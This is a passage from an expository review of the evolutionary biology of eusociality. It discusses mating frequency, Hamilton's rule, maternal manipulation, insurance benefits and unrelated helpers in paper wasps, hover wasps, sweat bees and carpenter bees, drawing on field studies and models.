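two mates: E¼/E₀ > (6 + 3p₀)/(5 + 3p₀ + p¼)

The fractions differ because a rare recessive allele first takes effect in colonies where the queen carries one copy and has mated with one male that carries it. If he is her only mate, half of her daughters get two copies and are sterile. If she has a second mate without the allele, only a quarter are sterile.

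If workers originally produced all the males (p₀ = 0), a colony with one father needs a 20% rise in output. In another example from Olejarz and colleagues, the queen produces 80% of the males at first and 90% once a quarter of the workers are sterile. The required rise is 2.7% with one mate and 1.2% with two. If output grows by 1.3% with each quarter of the workers that become sterile, the allele spreads when queens mate twice, because 1.3% is more than the required 1.2%. It does not spread when they mate once, because half the workers are then sterile and output rises by 2.6%, less than the required 2.7%. Olejarz and colleagues concluded that single mating is not crucial to the evolution of non-reproductive workers.

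Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, reanalysed the model with two changes. The first was to include alleles that make only some of their carriers sterile. The original model assumed that an allele for sterility affected all its carriers, so a colony with one father jumped to having half its workers sterile, even if a quarter would have been better. With partial alleles, a colony with one father can have any fraction of sterile workers up to a half, and a colony with two fathers any fraction up to a quarter, so single mating no longer rules out the levels of sterility that double mating allows.

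Second, they distinguished altruistic sterility from spiteful sterility, in which a worker that stops laying reduces the reproduction of the queen or other workers. The sterility in the example above is spiteful by this definition, because when a quarter of the workers stop laying, the workers' share of the males falls by half, so each worker that still lays has about a third fewer sons.

Davies and Gardner then generated 100,000 artificial relationships between sterility and colony output for each of several scenarios and counted the cases in which at least one sterility allele could spread.

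| How output varied with sterility | Type of sterility | Only with one mate | Only with two mates | With either | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Altruistic | 10,304 | 0 | 55,841 | 33,855 |
| At random | Spiteful | 3,738 | 1,840 | 64,996 | 29,426 |
| In a straight line | Altruistic | 4,142 | 0 | 41,183 | 54,675 |
| In a straight line | Spiteful | 896 | 0 | 46,105 | 52,999 |

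Altruistic sterility sometimes required single mating but never required double mating. This counters the claim that relatedness has no consistent effect, provided that both partial alleles and alleles with different patterns of dominance are available. If every sterility allele were dominant, double mating could still occasionally have the advantage. The number of mates made no difference in roughly 90% or more of the altruistic cases, a result Nonacs considers just as important. However, these percentages come from invented curves, so they cannot show how often the number of mates mattered in real insects.

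Neither model is about how workers first arose. Doebeli and Abouheif (2016), in *Modeling evolutionary transitions in social insects*, divide ant evolution into three steps: wingless workers that could still mate, workers that could lay only male eggs, and, in a few groups, workers without ovaries. They think the Olejarz model could apply to the second or third step but not to the first. Olejarz and colleagues were therefore too quick to take their result as a reason to revise the view that single mating was crucial to the evolution of eusociality.

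### Mothers who raise small daughters

Nonacs cites studies of several bees and wasps in which daughters who helped passed on fewer genes than they could have expected to by leaving. Field's point that a mother can gain by stunting her daughters may explain this.

Rees-Baylis, Pen and Kreider (2024), in *Maternal manipulation of offspring size can trigger the evolution of eusociality*, simulated haplodiploid insects with two broods a year. Daughters from the spring brood could breed in summer or help their mother raise her summer brood. The mother's genes determined how much food each spring daughter received, and so her size. The daughter's own genes determined whether, at that size, she stayed to help or left to breed.

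In the first version, a female of a given size gathered food equally well as a breeder or a helper. Helping evolved as long as mothers had fewer than about 1.3 mates on average, whether or not they controlled their daughters' size. Strict single mating was not necessary because some spring males survived to mate with summer females. This left summer males with fewer mating opportunities, which made the helpers' summer sisters more valuable than their less closely related brothers.

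In the second version, small females were worse at breeding than at helping. Mothers who could control size now evolved to produce smaller daughters, and eusocial nests were common at an average of 1.4 mates. At averages of 1.5 or more, some daughters helped while larger ones left to breed. When every mother had two mates, this mixture evolved in only six of 20 runs, and the other populations remained solitary. Helpers in those six runs averaged 2.8 in size, compared with about 4.2 under single mating and 5 at the start. A stronger disadvantage for small breeders made eusociality possible at higher mating frequencies.

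The mother succeeds by lowering c. Suppose she has two mates, and a normally fed daughter could either raise five young alone or add five to her mother's brood. Then b/c is 1, below the 1.33 needed, and the daughter should leave. If the mother underfeeds her so that she could raise only three young alone but still add 4.5 siblings, b/c is 1.5 and the daughter should stay. The mother also gains, because 4.5 extra offspring are worth 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 to her, compared with 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 for five grandchildren. Relatedness remains part of the explanation because the underfed daughter would gain nothing by helping a stranger.

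A mother is related by 0.5 to all her young, whoever their fathers are, so selection on her favours a daughter's helping whenever b exceeds half of c. Selection on the daughter favours helping only if b exceeds c when the mother has mated once, or 1.33 times c when there are two fathers. Their interests conflict only when b lies between the mother's limit and the daughter's, which is why helping evolved more easily under the mother's control in Liao and colleagues' rerun of the 2010 model. If helpers later become productive enough to raise b above the daughter's limit, the conflict disappears and the mother no longer needs to manipulate her.

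Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, replied that the simulation describes situations that have not occurred in nature. The model fixes the number of mates, and Rees-Baylis and colleagues themselves wrote that single mating might evolve if that number could change. They point to two bee species with small helpers and some multiple mating, which affects 20% of nests in *Halictus rubicundus* and 9.4% in *Ceratina calcarata*. Boomsma regards multiple mating in such bees as a fringe phenomenon. The simulation shows that strict single mating is not logically required for eusociality, but it cannot show whether any lineage actually became eusocial without it.

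Boomsma also objected that the monogamy hypothesis had always been about permanent castes, not helpers that could still breed. On this reading, models with flexible helpers, including those in which helpers inherit the nest, don't count against the hypothesis, but it also loses much of its support. In five of the eight lineages that Hughes and colleagues reconstructed, every female can still mate. Only the other three (the ants, the group that includes honeybees, and the yellowjackets and hornets) contain species whose workers cannot.

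Even in ants, the origin of permanent castes is hard to locate. Turner infers that workers in the common ancestor of living ants could probably still mate, and that their descendants lost this ability about 16 times and gained it five times. If permanent castes begin with a physical difference between queens and workers, ants may have evolved them once. If they begin when workers can no longer mate, ants evolved them many times, and a full test would require knowing the queen's mating habits at each origin.

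### Which kind of driver single mating could be

The mating records best support relatedness as a necessary condition for eusociality. Helping in ants, bees and wasps appears to have begun in families where helpers were about as closely related to their siblings as to their own offspring, and no reconstructed lineage began with high levels of multiple mating. The evidence that mating had to be strictly single is weaker. Some sweat bees occasionally mate twice today, and an ancestor that did the same would have needed only a slightly larger benefit from helping.

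The records do not show that relatedness separated the lineages that became eusocial from those that remained solitary. Showing this would require evidence that eusociality arose less often among solitary insects whose females mate with several males. If females mated once in nearly all of these lineages, the difference must lie in b and c in Hamilton's rule.

Wilson's objection that single mating was already common among solitary insects weakens his own argument that high relatedness was a result of eusociality. If solitary mothers already mated once, their young were full siblings before any daughter stayed to help. High relatedness within families would then have preceded eusociality, even though it was not what made particular species eusocial.

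## Paper wasps and hover wasps, and helping as insurance against death

A daughter whose mother mated once should help whenever she can raise more siblings than offspring. In simple wasp societies, helpers have much the same bodies as breeders, so it is hard to see how she could. One explanation is that adult wasps often die before their young are grown. A larva needs weeks of care, and if its mother nests alone and dies in that time, it usually dies too. But when a helper in a group dies, the survivors can finish raising the larvae she fed.

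Queller described a related advantage in *The evolution of eusociality: reproductive head starts of workers* (1989). A daughter who stays finds half-grown larvae already in the nest and may bring some of them to independence within days, whereas a daughter who leaves must start with eggs. Using published data on four species of paper wasps and their relatives, he found that short adult lives and slow-growing young together gave helpers a large advantage. In 1990 Raghavendra Gadagkar called the benefit of having others complete one's work "assured fitness returns". Queller's *Extended parental care and the origin of eusociality* (1994) added models of groups of short-lived adults whose overlapping care outlasts any one of them. He thought this might explain both the origin of workers and the later success of social insects against solitary competitors.

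### A worked example

The following illustration uses figures from paper wasps, but nobody has measured the resulting percentages in a real population. In *Polistes gallicus*, a generation takes about 39 days and workers live 19.2 days on average, so about one in 19 dies each day. Suppose that all adults face this risk at every age, that the brood needs the same amount of care each day, and that someone always survives to finish a dead helper's work.

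A lone female completes a brood only if she lives for all 39 days. The probability is

e^(−39/19.2) = 0.13

A helper who dies on day 13 has done a third of her work, and because others do the rest, a third of the result counts as hers. Averaging over every possible day of death, and including helpers who survive to the end, gives her an expected share of

(1 − e^(−39/19.2)) / (39/19.2) = 0.43

Across five species, paper wasp foundresses live on average about 5.8 times as long as workers. The second row of the table shows the result of the same calculation with that longer lifespan.

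| Average adult life | Lone female's chance of finishing | Share of work credited to a helper | Helper's advantage (b/c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 13% | 43% | 3.3 |
| 111 days | 70% | 84% | 1.2 |

When life is short, insurance by itself makes helping 3.3 times as productive as nesting alone, which exceeds the ratio of 2 that a daughter needs even if her mother has mated with very many males. When life is long, the ratio is 1.2, which is enough if the mother mated once but not if she mated twice. The wasps in the two rows have the same genetics and skills, so the difference comes entirely from how quickly adults die.

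The example probably overstates how much the first helpers gained. At the higher death rate, a mother and one daughter alone on a nest would both die within 39 days about 75% of the time, unless new adults emerged first. Workers also do the dangerous foraging, so a solitary ancestor may have lived longer than they do. But she could not have lived as safely as a modern foundress, who can stay at home once her workers emerge. Her death rate may have been between those in the two rows.

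Queller's head start gives the same 43% if the nest contains equal numbers of larvae of every age, because that is a helper's average chance of surviving until the larvae mature. Adding the two benefits together would be a mistake, because it could give two helpers full credit for the same larva, one for starting to raise it and the other for finishing. Biologists have disputed some estimates of the advantages of group life because of such double counting.

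Insurance should matter most in species that feed their larvae gradually, since the young then depend on adults for longer. But Bonifacii and Field, in *Extended parental care in the mass provisioning silk wasp, Microstigmus rosae*, describe a wasp that supplies all the food at the start and keeps caring for its young afterward. Insurance may therefore matter in some species that don't feed their larvae gradually.

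### Removing helpers from their nests

A direct test of the argument is to remove a helper and see whether the larvae she fed survive. Researchers in Malaysia did this with the hover wasp *Liostenogaster flavolineata*, whose adult life expectancy is shorter than the time the young take to develop. They removed some of the helpers from nests with several females, leaving each group with more brood than a group of its new size normally rears. The remaining wasps raised the larger extra brood to maturity but not the smaller, which they may have fed to the larger. The extra work did not shorten the adults' lives or slow the development of the young.

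Shreeves, Cant and colleagues (2003), in *Insurance-based advantages for subordinate co-foundresses in a temperate paper wasp*, repeated the test with *Polistes dominula*, which older papers call *dominulus*. Its foundresses build nests in spring, either alone or in small groups in which one female lays nearly all the eggs. When a lone foundress died, her offspring failed. But after the researchers removed helpers from groups, the remaining foundresses again reared more young than groups of their size usually do, even when the removals were made long before any workers emerged.

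The hover wasps probably had some help from new recruits. The reduced *Polistes* groups neither attracted more joiners nor foraged harder. They probably coped by feeding small larvae to large ones, so the older larvae that a dead helper had helped rear survived at the expense of the younger ones. Shreeves and colleagues suggest that birds and mammals may lack this advantage because they cannot use their youngest offspring as a food store in the same way.

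These experiments are strong evidence that a group preserves much of a dead helper's work. They don't establish that a helper gains more than she would by nesting alone, because that also depends on how much she adds while alive. For *P. dominula*, Leadbeater, Carruthers and colleagues (2011), in *Nest Inheritance Is the Missing Source of Direct Fitness*, cite earlier estimates that one extra foundress increases a group's output so little that even the queen's full sister would apparently do better by leaving. A full sister is related to the queen's young by only 0.375, so she needs a b/c of at least 1.33 if helping brings her no offspring of her own.

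Groups might also be less likely to lose the whole nest. Shreeves and colleagues looked for this second kind of insurance and did not find it. In a much larger sample from southern Spain, Leadbeater and colleagues found that nests with more foundresses were less likely to fail because of predation or the loss of the foundresses, especially early in the season. Perhaps the earlier study was too small to detect the difference, or the two populations faced different dangers.

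### Helpers who are not relatives

In *Unrelated helpers in a social insect* (2000), Queller and colleagues described *P. dominula* females that help females they are not related to. Insurance cannot explain this, because saving a stranger's larvae passes on none of the helper's genes by descent. Milius reported in *Why is that wasp helping?* that about a third of females nested with an unrelated female, and called this the first known case of social insect helpers that were neither close kin nor slaves. These females could have nested alone. Queller and colleagues concluded that the only significant benefit they got was a chance to reproduce later, particularly if the queen died.

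Groups in other populations also include both relatives and non-relatives. Zanette and Field, in *Genetic relatedness in early associations of Polistes dominulus*, sampled 180 groups at two sites in south-western Spain and found that average relatedness within groups was between 0.189 and 0.491. In at least three populations, 15–35% of helpers are unrelated to the queen.

To find out whether the chance of reproducing later is worth the wait, Leadbeater and colleagues followed 1,113 foundresses on 228 natural nests through the 2008 season. They marked each female, took a tissue sample from her leg, and identified the dominant female of each group by watching the wasps and testing the first offspring. They collected batches of nests at four points in the season and used genetic markers to find the mother of every pupa. More than half of the nests had failed before their collection date, and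 they counted the helpers on those nests as having produced no pupae in that period.

Helpers produced more offspring of their own than lone foundresses. The difference arose in summer, when lone foundresses in the sample produced no pupae. Summer offspring are also the most likely to breed. The researchers painted date marks on 3,072 young females from another 145 nests, and 90% of those they saw starting nests the following spring had emerged in the two summer periods.

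Of the helpers' offspring, 32% came from eggs laid while the queen was still in charge, and 68% came after a helper had inherited the nest. Inheritance was uncommon, since the original queen kept her position all season on an estimated 87% of nests. But a helper who succeeded her took over a working colony. Helpers gained most from inheritance in medium-sized groups, because small groups failed more often and large ones had too many rivals for the succession. Even without inheritance, helpers on average produced at least as many young as lone foundresses.

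The comparison is imperfect because the wasps that stayed alone once groups had settled, only about 4%, may have been weaker than average or had poorer nest sites. Their failure therefore does not show exactly what a typical helper would have achieved alone. An experiment that forced randomly chosen helpers to nest alone would give a better estimate of c.

The results still explain why an unrelated female might join a nest. Her direct gain makes c, her net loss of offspring, zero or negative, so she can benefit even at r = 0. Unrelated helpers had about as many offspring of their own as related helpers. Related helpers also gained through the queen's offspring, usually more than they gained directly, so kinship remained important to most helpers in the population. *High indirect fitness benefits for helpers across the nesting cycle* (Southon, Bell and Graystock, 2019) also found large gains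 through relatives in the tropical paper wasp *Polistes canadensis*.

It is less clear why an unrelated helper works when she could save her energy and wait for the queen to die. *Unrelated Helpers in a Primitively Eusocial Wasp*, an earlier study by Leadbeater's group, found that unrelated helpers foraged and defended the nest as much as related ones. The wasps may be unable to tell which nestmates are kin. At least 12.8% of the unrelated helpers in the 2008 sample had a sister who was the dominant female on a nearby nest, where they would presumably have done better. A helper may also gain by feeding larvae that will become her workforce if she inherits the nest.

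Field and Cant found that, in both paper wasps and hover wasps, helpers closer to inheriting worked less. Foraging is dangerous, and a likely heir has more to lose by dying. Hamilton's rule can account for this because its cost term, c, includes future offspring, but a biologist who counted only the eggs a helper lays this month would underestimate c.

### What foundress groups can say about workers

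Paper wasps and hover wasps count as eusocial under broad definitions, but their unrelated helpers are a poor model for permanent workers. A subordinate foundress has mated and can become a queen. Most of the benefit of her position comes from that ability, so selection should preserve it. A permanent worker has lost it, so she cannot make up for the reproduction she gives up to help an unrelated queen by later taking that queen's place.

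Inheritance works against the evolution of permanent workers. When a new queen takes over, the old queen's daughters may end up raising a cousin's or a stranger's young. Leadbeater and colleagues think this fall in relatedness helps explain why *Polistes* never evolved a committed worker caste. Founding in groups also appears to have evolved later, because the ancestral paper wasps founded their nests alone, so the first workers in this lineage were probably daughters who helped their mothers.

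In many ants, too, unrelated queens often start a colony together, but the workers are the founding queens' daughters. According to *Ecological Drivers of Non-kin Cooperation in the Hymenoptera* (2022), these partnerships usually end when the first workers emerge and the surplus queens are killed. The review concludes that cooperation between non-relatives in these insects is rarely, if ever, altruistic.

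The unrelated helpers of *P. dominula* are thus good evidence that ecology and the chance of inheritance can produce helping without kinship, as Foster and colleagues had already acknowledged in their reply to Wilson. But these helpers are not evidence that lifelong sterility could evolve in the same way. Inheritance may still have mattered to the first daughters who stayed at home, since a daughter can also replace her mother.

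### Risk and return

Field and Toyoizumi changed the assumption about queen replacement, among other assumptions, in the 2015 model by Fu and colleagues. In that 2015 model, a eusocial queen risks dying before her investment in workers has paid off. In one example, eusocial lineages were more likely than solitary ones to die out across about half of the conditions examined, even when a group of three was 20 times as productive as a lone female.

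As in the 2010 model, workers add nothing below a critical group size, and the group disappears when its queen dies. When a lone female dies, only her own nest is lost, and her grown daughters are already breeding elsewhere. The model therefore leaves out life insurance, and in it a queen's death harms her group more than a lone female's death harms her family.

Field and Toyoizumi changed the assumptions separately, using groups of up to three. A solitary female produced offspring at a rate of 0.12, and a group of three at 0.45.

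| Change to the model | Effect on eusociality compared with solitary life |
|---|---|
| A worker replaces a dead queen | Now does better |
| Every worker adds the same amount, starting with the first | Now does better |
| Workers can die individually | Does worse than before |
| All three changes together | Does better, whatever the share of daughters that stay |

The last row is the most realistic for simple wasp and bee societies. Queens are routinely replaceable in the hover wasps and paper wasps studied so far, and one or two workers are enough to raise a nest's output. But solitary life would do better if each worker added less to the birth rate than a lone female's 0.12. This condition is close to Hamilton's rule at r = 1, the relatedness in this asexual model. In the example, each worker adds 0.165, which is 38% above the threshold. Field and Toyoizumi give several reasons why even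 the first workers could have passed it. A worker can start on half-grown larvae, and others can finish her work if she dies. She also brings in food for the queen's young, and with even one worker the nest is guarded almost all the time.

They also assumed that replacing a queen does the colony no harm. In *P. canadensis*, removing the queen sets off violent fights among the workers (Neuroscience News, *Compensator Wasps Proven to Save Colonies from Chaos*). The colony survives because some wasps stay out of the fighting and do more foraging and brood care. In *P. dominula*, succession follows a convention and causes little disruption. The harm therefore varies even within one genus, though the queen's death doesn't destroy the colony in either species.

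Colonies with distinct castes also have partial insurance. Honeybee workers can raise a new queen from the brood, and workers in many other species can at least lay male eggs and raise the queen's remaining young. Only about nine genera of ants and one of stingless bees have both a single queen and workers that cannot lay eggs.

Group life also has a risk, however, because all the brood is in one place. Field and Toyoizumi give the example of a mother who produces two daughters and then dies. Before the daughters breed, predators or some other disaster destroy half of all nests at random. The average number of offspring is the same whether or not the daughters nest together, but the chance that the family dies out is 50% if they share a nest and 25% if they nest separately.

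Staying together therefore insures against the deaths of individual adults but increases exposure to the loss of the nest. To explain helping ecologically, we need to know which danger was greater. Frequent deaths on foraging trips favour staying in a group, whereas frequent attacks that destroy whole nests favour dispersal unless extra adults can prevent them, as they apparently did in the Spanish population.

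### Workers who help to raise more workers

Early helpers may have another advantage, because some of the young they raise become helpers too. Viviana Di Pietro, Ricardo Caliari Oliveira and Tom Wenseleers measured this in *P. gallicus* in *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*. In June 2022 they collected 20 nests near Barcelona, each with a single foundress whose first workers were just emerging. They randomly assigned each nest to lose none, about a quarter or about half of its new workers until the colony began to produce males and future queens. The removals imitated an ancestor in which only some daughters stayed at home.

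Eight nests failed before producing any males or future queens, which left 12 colonies, four for each treatment. Failures were no more common in one treatment than another. The remaining colonies all switched to producing males and future queens at about the same time, 71% of the way through the season.

A colony's final output rose in proportion to the total number of workers it had produced, so each worker was about equally useful in small and large colonies. But output rose faster and faster with the share of daughters allowed to stay. The reason is that the number of workers itself grows like compound interest. In the model that the researchers fitted to these data, the change in the number of living workers, W, is

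dW/dt = s × b × (W + 1) − μ × W

Here b is the number of young that each adult adds per day, not the benefit in Hamilton's rule, and the 1 stands for the foundress. The fraction of young that become workers is s, and μ is the workers' death rate. The best fit to the data was b = 0.094, and μ was 1/19.2, or 0.052. With these values, each worker more than replaces herself with new workers only if s is above 0.55.

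The table shows how many living workers the equation gives when the colony switches to producing males and future queens. The last column uses the conditions that Di Pietro and colleagues assumed for an ancestor, in which half of the early young are male and the colony switches halfway through the season.

| Share of early daughters that stay | Workers in *P. gallicus* today | Workers in the assumed ancestor |
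|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 10 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 38 | 2.0 |

Doubling the share of daughters that stay makes the workforce about 14 times as large in the living species, but only about three times as large in the ancestor, because males do not help and s can never exceed 0.5. Most of the acceleration in the experiment therefore depends on an all-female early brood, which probably evolved after workers did. Returns in the ancestor would have been closer to linear.

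Even the weaker acceleration affects which mating habits favour helping. If a father carries a rare allele for staying and is the mother's only mate, all her daughters inherit it. If she has a second mate without the allele, only half do. Double mating puts the allele in more families, but each has less than half as many workers (0.6 instead of 2.0 in the table). Olejarz and colleagues found that double mating could sometimes favour helping more than single mating when a few sterile workers provided most of the benefit. The wasp data suggest instead that the first helpers add less than later ones.

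Di Pietro and colleagues then asked when the allele would spread in the ancestral population. Under single mating it could do so even if a helper raised young no faster than a lone mother. A worker who lives for the average 19.2 days raises roughly 0.094 × 19.2 = 1.8 young. Each sibling counts half as much as she does in passing on her genes, so by helping she gives up 1 and gains about 0.9. Two further effects can make up the small difference. Some of the sisters she raises will also help, and young that emerge later have less time to die before they mate. At the measured birth rate, even under single mating the allele could spread only if the switch to producing future queens came before about 70% of the season had passed. With a higher birth rate, it could also spread under double or triple mating.

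This is a second way b can exceed c without any special skill. It does not involve insurance, because the model leaves out the death of the foundress. If lone mothers had often died in midseason, helping would probably have had a larger advantage than it does in the model.

Another assumption favours helping, namely that a daughter who leaves early in the season raises no young that year and has to survive until the mating period at the season's end. She therefore gives up less by helping than would a female who could start a nest at once and raise a summer brood. In a species with two broods a year, like the one that Rees-Baylis and colleagues simulated, the same birth rate might not be enough to favour helping.

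Population size also matters, because in an effective population of about 100, chance can eliminate an allele unless it provides an advantage of more than about 1%. An allele that made nearly all early daughters stay passed this threshold more easily than one that affected only a few. Di Pietro and colleagues conclude that the first alleles for helping may have had large effects, whereas many inclusive fitness models assume very small ones.

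Twelve colonies from one site are a small sample, but they are enough to reject a straight-line relationship between the share of daughters that stay and the colony's output, since a straight line fitted far worse than the model. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, because a line with a single bend fitted only slightly worse than the model. The results do not contradict *Predictors of nest growth*, which found diminishing returns in founding groups of *P. dominula*, because that study concerned the value of an additional foundress, who competes with the others to reproduce. Di Pietro and colleagues varied the share of daughters who stayed with a single mother.

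The largest uncertainty is the choice of species. Paper wasps have been eusocial for about 50 million years. Di Pietro and colleagues chose *P. gallicus*, in which colonies always have workers, over species that are only sometimes social. They argued that those species would also have become fully eusocial if their ecology had favoured it strongly enough. This is a reasonable argument for measuring the benefit of helping in *P. gallicus*. But the experiment could not measure what an early daughter would have gained by leaving, because the researchers removed the "leavers" and did not let them breed. Measuring that gain requires a species in which some females still nest alone.

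## Bees whose females can nest alone or in groups

In some species of sweat bee, females nest alone or in groups at the same site in the same summer. The number of offspring that lone females raise shows roughly what a helper gives up (c), and comparing it with the number raised in groups helps to estimate what a helper adds (b). Relatedness (r) can be estimated from genetic markers in the same bees. The nests have much the same soil, weather and predators, so the main difference between them is whether females nest alone or together, provided that the lone females are not weaker bees.

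### Lone and shared nests in Sapporo

Yagi and Hasegawa (2012), in *A halictid bee with sympatric solitary and eusocial nests offers evidence for Hamilton's rule*, studied *Lasioglossum baleicum* at two sites in northern Japan. A female that survives the winter digs a nest in May and raises a first brood alone. In July she usually starts a second brood. Her grown daughters can then help her, nest alone, move into another female's nest or hibernate early.

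The researchers marked the bees in July and dug up 33 nests in late August of 2009 and 2010. Each larva has its own cell with a ball of pollen, so the researchers could count both the cells built and the young that survived. They also dissected the females to look for signs of egg-laying and used five genetic markers to determine how the bees were related. The table gives totals from their nest-by-nest records.

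| Females in the nest | Nests | Brood cells | Surviving young | Survival | Young per nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One first-brood female | 5 | 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.2 |
| Mother and one daughter | 9 | 112 | 105 | 94% | 11.7 |
| Mother and one unrelated female | 4 | 37 | 35 | 95% | 8.8 |
| All shared nests | 28 | 286 | 263 | 92% | 9.4 |

Lone females lost nearly all their young, and one companion was enough to prevent this. Yagi and Hasegawa compared averages instead of totals and estimated that survival was about nine times as high in shared nests. The number of cells per female did not differ significantly between lone and shared nests, so the advantage came from keeping larvae alive.

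The researchers suspected the ant *Tetramorium tsushimae* of taking the brood. Its scouts search the ground for food and recruit nestmates. A bee can kill a scout but cannot stop a mass raid, and two bees can inspect the cells more often than one. They found these ants in nests where most cells were empty and saw ants carry off a pupa, but they did not measure how many larvae the ants took.

The companion could be an unrelated female. Such females had moved into many nests and laid eggs there, and their relatedness to the queen's young was about zero (0.003). The workers were all daughters of the queen and had laid no eggs. Most queens had mated once and a few twice, so the workers were raising mostly full siblings.

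The evidence from the five lone females is the weakest part of the study. All belonged to the first brood, and Yagi and Hasegawa thought they had probably lost their mothers by accident. If the same attack killed both the mother and the young in the cells, the attack would explain the nest's failure better than the female's being alone. One nest counts against this explanation, because two sisters without a mother still raised young from six of their seven cells. But 11 of the 20 cells in lone nests belonged to a single female, and one attack could have emptied them all. Removing companions from randomly chosen nests would be a better test.

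### What a daughter gains by working

Yagi and Hasegawa divided the queen's young equally between her and her workers, which credited each worker with 4.3 siblings on average. At r = 0.5 these siblings count as 2.15, and the 0.2 offspring of a lone female count as 0.1. The equal division is arbitrary, because b should include only the young added by a worker's help. That number can't be estimated from this sample, because no mother in it spent the second season alone.

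A mother and one daughter together raised 11.7 young on average, and the daughter would have raised 0.2 by herself. Helping is therefore better for the daughter than nesting alone unless the mother could have raised about 11.5 young without her. That is unlikely if lone mothers lose larvae as lone daughters do.

Nesting alone is not the only alternative, however. Females who moved into other nests had about 1.4 offspring of their own, seven times as many as lone females. A daughter should prefer working for her mother to joining another nest only if

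r × 4.3 > 0.5 × 1.4

which requires r to be above 0.17. Against nesting alone, the same calculation requires r to be only about 0.02. The benefit of company thus explains why females share nests, but relatedness helps to explain why some of them lay no eggs there. This is still tentative, as the measured difference in inclusive fitness between workers and intruders was not statistically significant.

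Early hibernation is harder to assess because the female breeds in the following year. She is related by 0.5 to her own offspring, while a worker is related by 0.375 to the offspring of the siblings she raises. If early hibernators and these siblings survive the winter equally well, a worker must raise more than 0.5/0.375 = 1.33 siblings to do better. The estimate of 4.3 is well above this, though nobody measured how many early hibernators survived.

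### Grouping as the "main driver"

In 2018 Yusaku Ohkubo, Hasegawa and colleagues used the same species to estimate how much each factor contributed. They attributed about 92% of a worker's inclusive fitness to the benefits of grouping and concluded that grouping was the main driver of social evolution in this bee. Hokkaido University's press release, *Evolution*, is subtitled "Genetics doesn't matter much in forming society".

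The subtitle goes too far. Most of the remaining 8% or so is the extra benefit from a worker's relatedness of 0.75 to her full sisters, so its small size is evidence against the haplodiploidy hypothesis, not against kinship in general. The 92% already includes ordinary family relatedness, because a sterile worker who raised 4.3 unrelated young would gain nothing from them, however well the group protected them.

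In the 2018 study, nesting in groups multiplied the number of surviving young several times, whereas an increase in relatedness from 0.5 to 0.75 can multiply the genetic value of each by at most 1.5. In this species, then, ecology explains why group nests do better than solitary ones. Relatedness is still necessary for a worker who lays no eggs, because she can pass on her genes only by helping relatives.

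### How often biologists have tested the rule

Yagi and Hasegawa described their study as the first direct test of Hamilton's rule in a eusocial species. The 2010 *Nature* paper had also encouraged the view that biologists measured r and assumed the rest of the rule held. To correct this impression, Bourke (2014), in *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution*, identified 12 studies of natural populations with enough data to estimate all three terms. He left out Yagi and Hasegawa's study because it estimated inclusive fitness in another way.

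Nine of the 12 studies concerned insects, and the other three concerned salamanders, wild turkeys and white-fronted bee-eaters. In ten studies, animals that behaved socially had fewer offspring of their own. The rule favoured the behaviour under all conditions in five of these ten cases and under some conditions in three more. In one case it made no difference, and in one the rule predicted that the behaviour should not occur. The table shows the three cases in which the result depended on the conditions.

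| Species | Behaviour | Favoured | Not favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter bee, *Xylocopa sulcatipes* | Guarding a shared nest | 1986 | 1987, when few females tried to seize nests |
| Paper wasp, *Polistes annularis* | Joining other foundresses | 1978, in groups of two or three | 1977, a drought year, and larger groups in 1978 |
| Paper wasp, *Polistes fuscatus* | Joining other foundresses | Groups of two | Groups of three to nine |

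These studies refute the claim that nobody had measured every term of Hamilton's rule, and they show that b and c can change from one year to the next. They provide less evidence about the origin of workers, because most of the wasp studies concern foundresses that join others of their own generation. Only one study, of the sweat bee *Lasioglossum malachurum*, explicitly compared being a worker with nesting alone, and it is the one in which the rule was not satisfied. The workers gained too little through relatives to make up for the offspring they gave up.

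The researchers who studied *L. malachurum* suggested that queens manipulate their daughters into helping. According to *Environmental barriers to sociality in an obligate eusocial sweat bee*, first-brood females are on average about 15% smaller than foundresses, which fits Field's argument that a mother can gain by stunting a daughter. Bourke doubts that manipulation explains the origin of eusociality in sweat bees generally. Alternatively, lone nesting may be a poor measure of c, because every *L. malachurum* population studied so far is social and a normal female would rarely nest alone.

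Bourke also pointed out that, in species with optional helping, nobody had yet shown that helping is more common where Hamilton's rule favours it than where it does not. Measuring r, b and c in a single population shows whether the rule fits, but comparing the frequency of helping across conditions would test its predictions.

### Carpenter bees and contested nests

Carpenter bees bore tunnels in wood, and females fight over existing tunnels because new ones take so much work. In *X. sulcatipes*, a guard frees the owner to forage and makes it less likely that another female will seize the nest. In 1987, when few females tried to seize nests, lone females did better and guarding no longer brought a net benefit, even though guards were no less closely related to the owners than before.

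Competition can also bring unrelated females together. In *Xylocopa pubescens*, a female who loses control of her nest may stay as a guard instead of leaving to start a new one. If she is unrelated to the new owner, she needs some direct benefit from staying, such as a chance to regain the nest. Bourke reports that social females in this species gain some offspring by inheriting nests or laying eggs in them, but usually fewer than they would have had alone. On average, therefore, their help depends on gains through relatives.

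Wilson and Hölldobler cited a carpenter bee as evidence against kin selection in 2005. A shortage of nests may also explain why females of this bee nest in groups, since when nests are scarce, a female can benefit from waiting for a vacancy even among unrelated bees.

### Moving bees between climates

In the sweat bee *Halictus rubicundus*, whether daughters help depends on the length of the summer. *Genetic differentiation at extreme latitudes in the socially plastic sweat bee Halictus rubicundus* describes the usual pattern in Britain and North America. In warm places, a mother has time for two broods, and daughters from the first help raise the second. In the north and at high altitude, a mother has time for only one brood, and every female is solitary.

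*Variation in season length and development time* estimates a season of about 120 days around Crested Butte, Colorado, where the bees are solitary, and about 154 days in neighbouring Almont, where they are social. In the paper's model, which varies only season length and the time that young take to develop, the change from solitary to social life falls between those two season lengths.

Such a pattern could also arise if northern and southern bees had different genes for social behaviour. Field and his colleagues tested this in 2010 by moving *H. rubicundus* between sites in Britain and Ireland. Some females from solitary northern populations produced workers when they nested in the south, and southern females that were moved north nested alone. The local season therefore largely determined whether the bees nested alone or in groups. *Consequences of a warming climate for social organisation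 in sweat bees* concludes more generally that differences in social behaviour between populations need not be fixed genetically.

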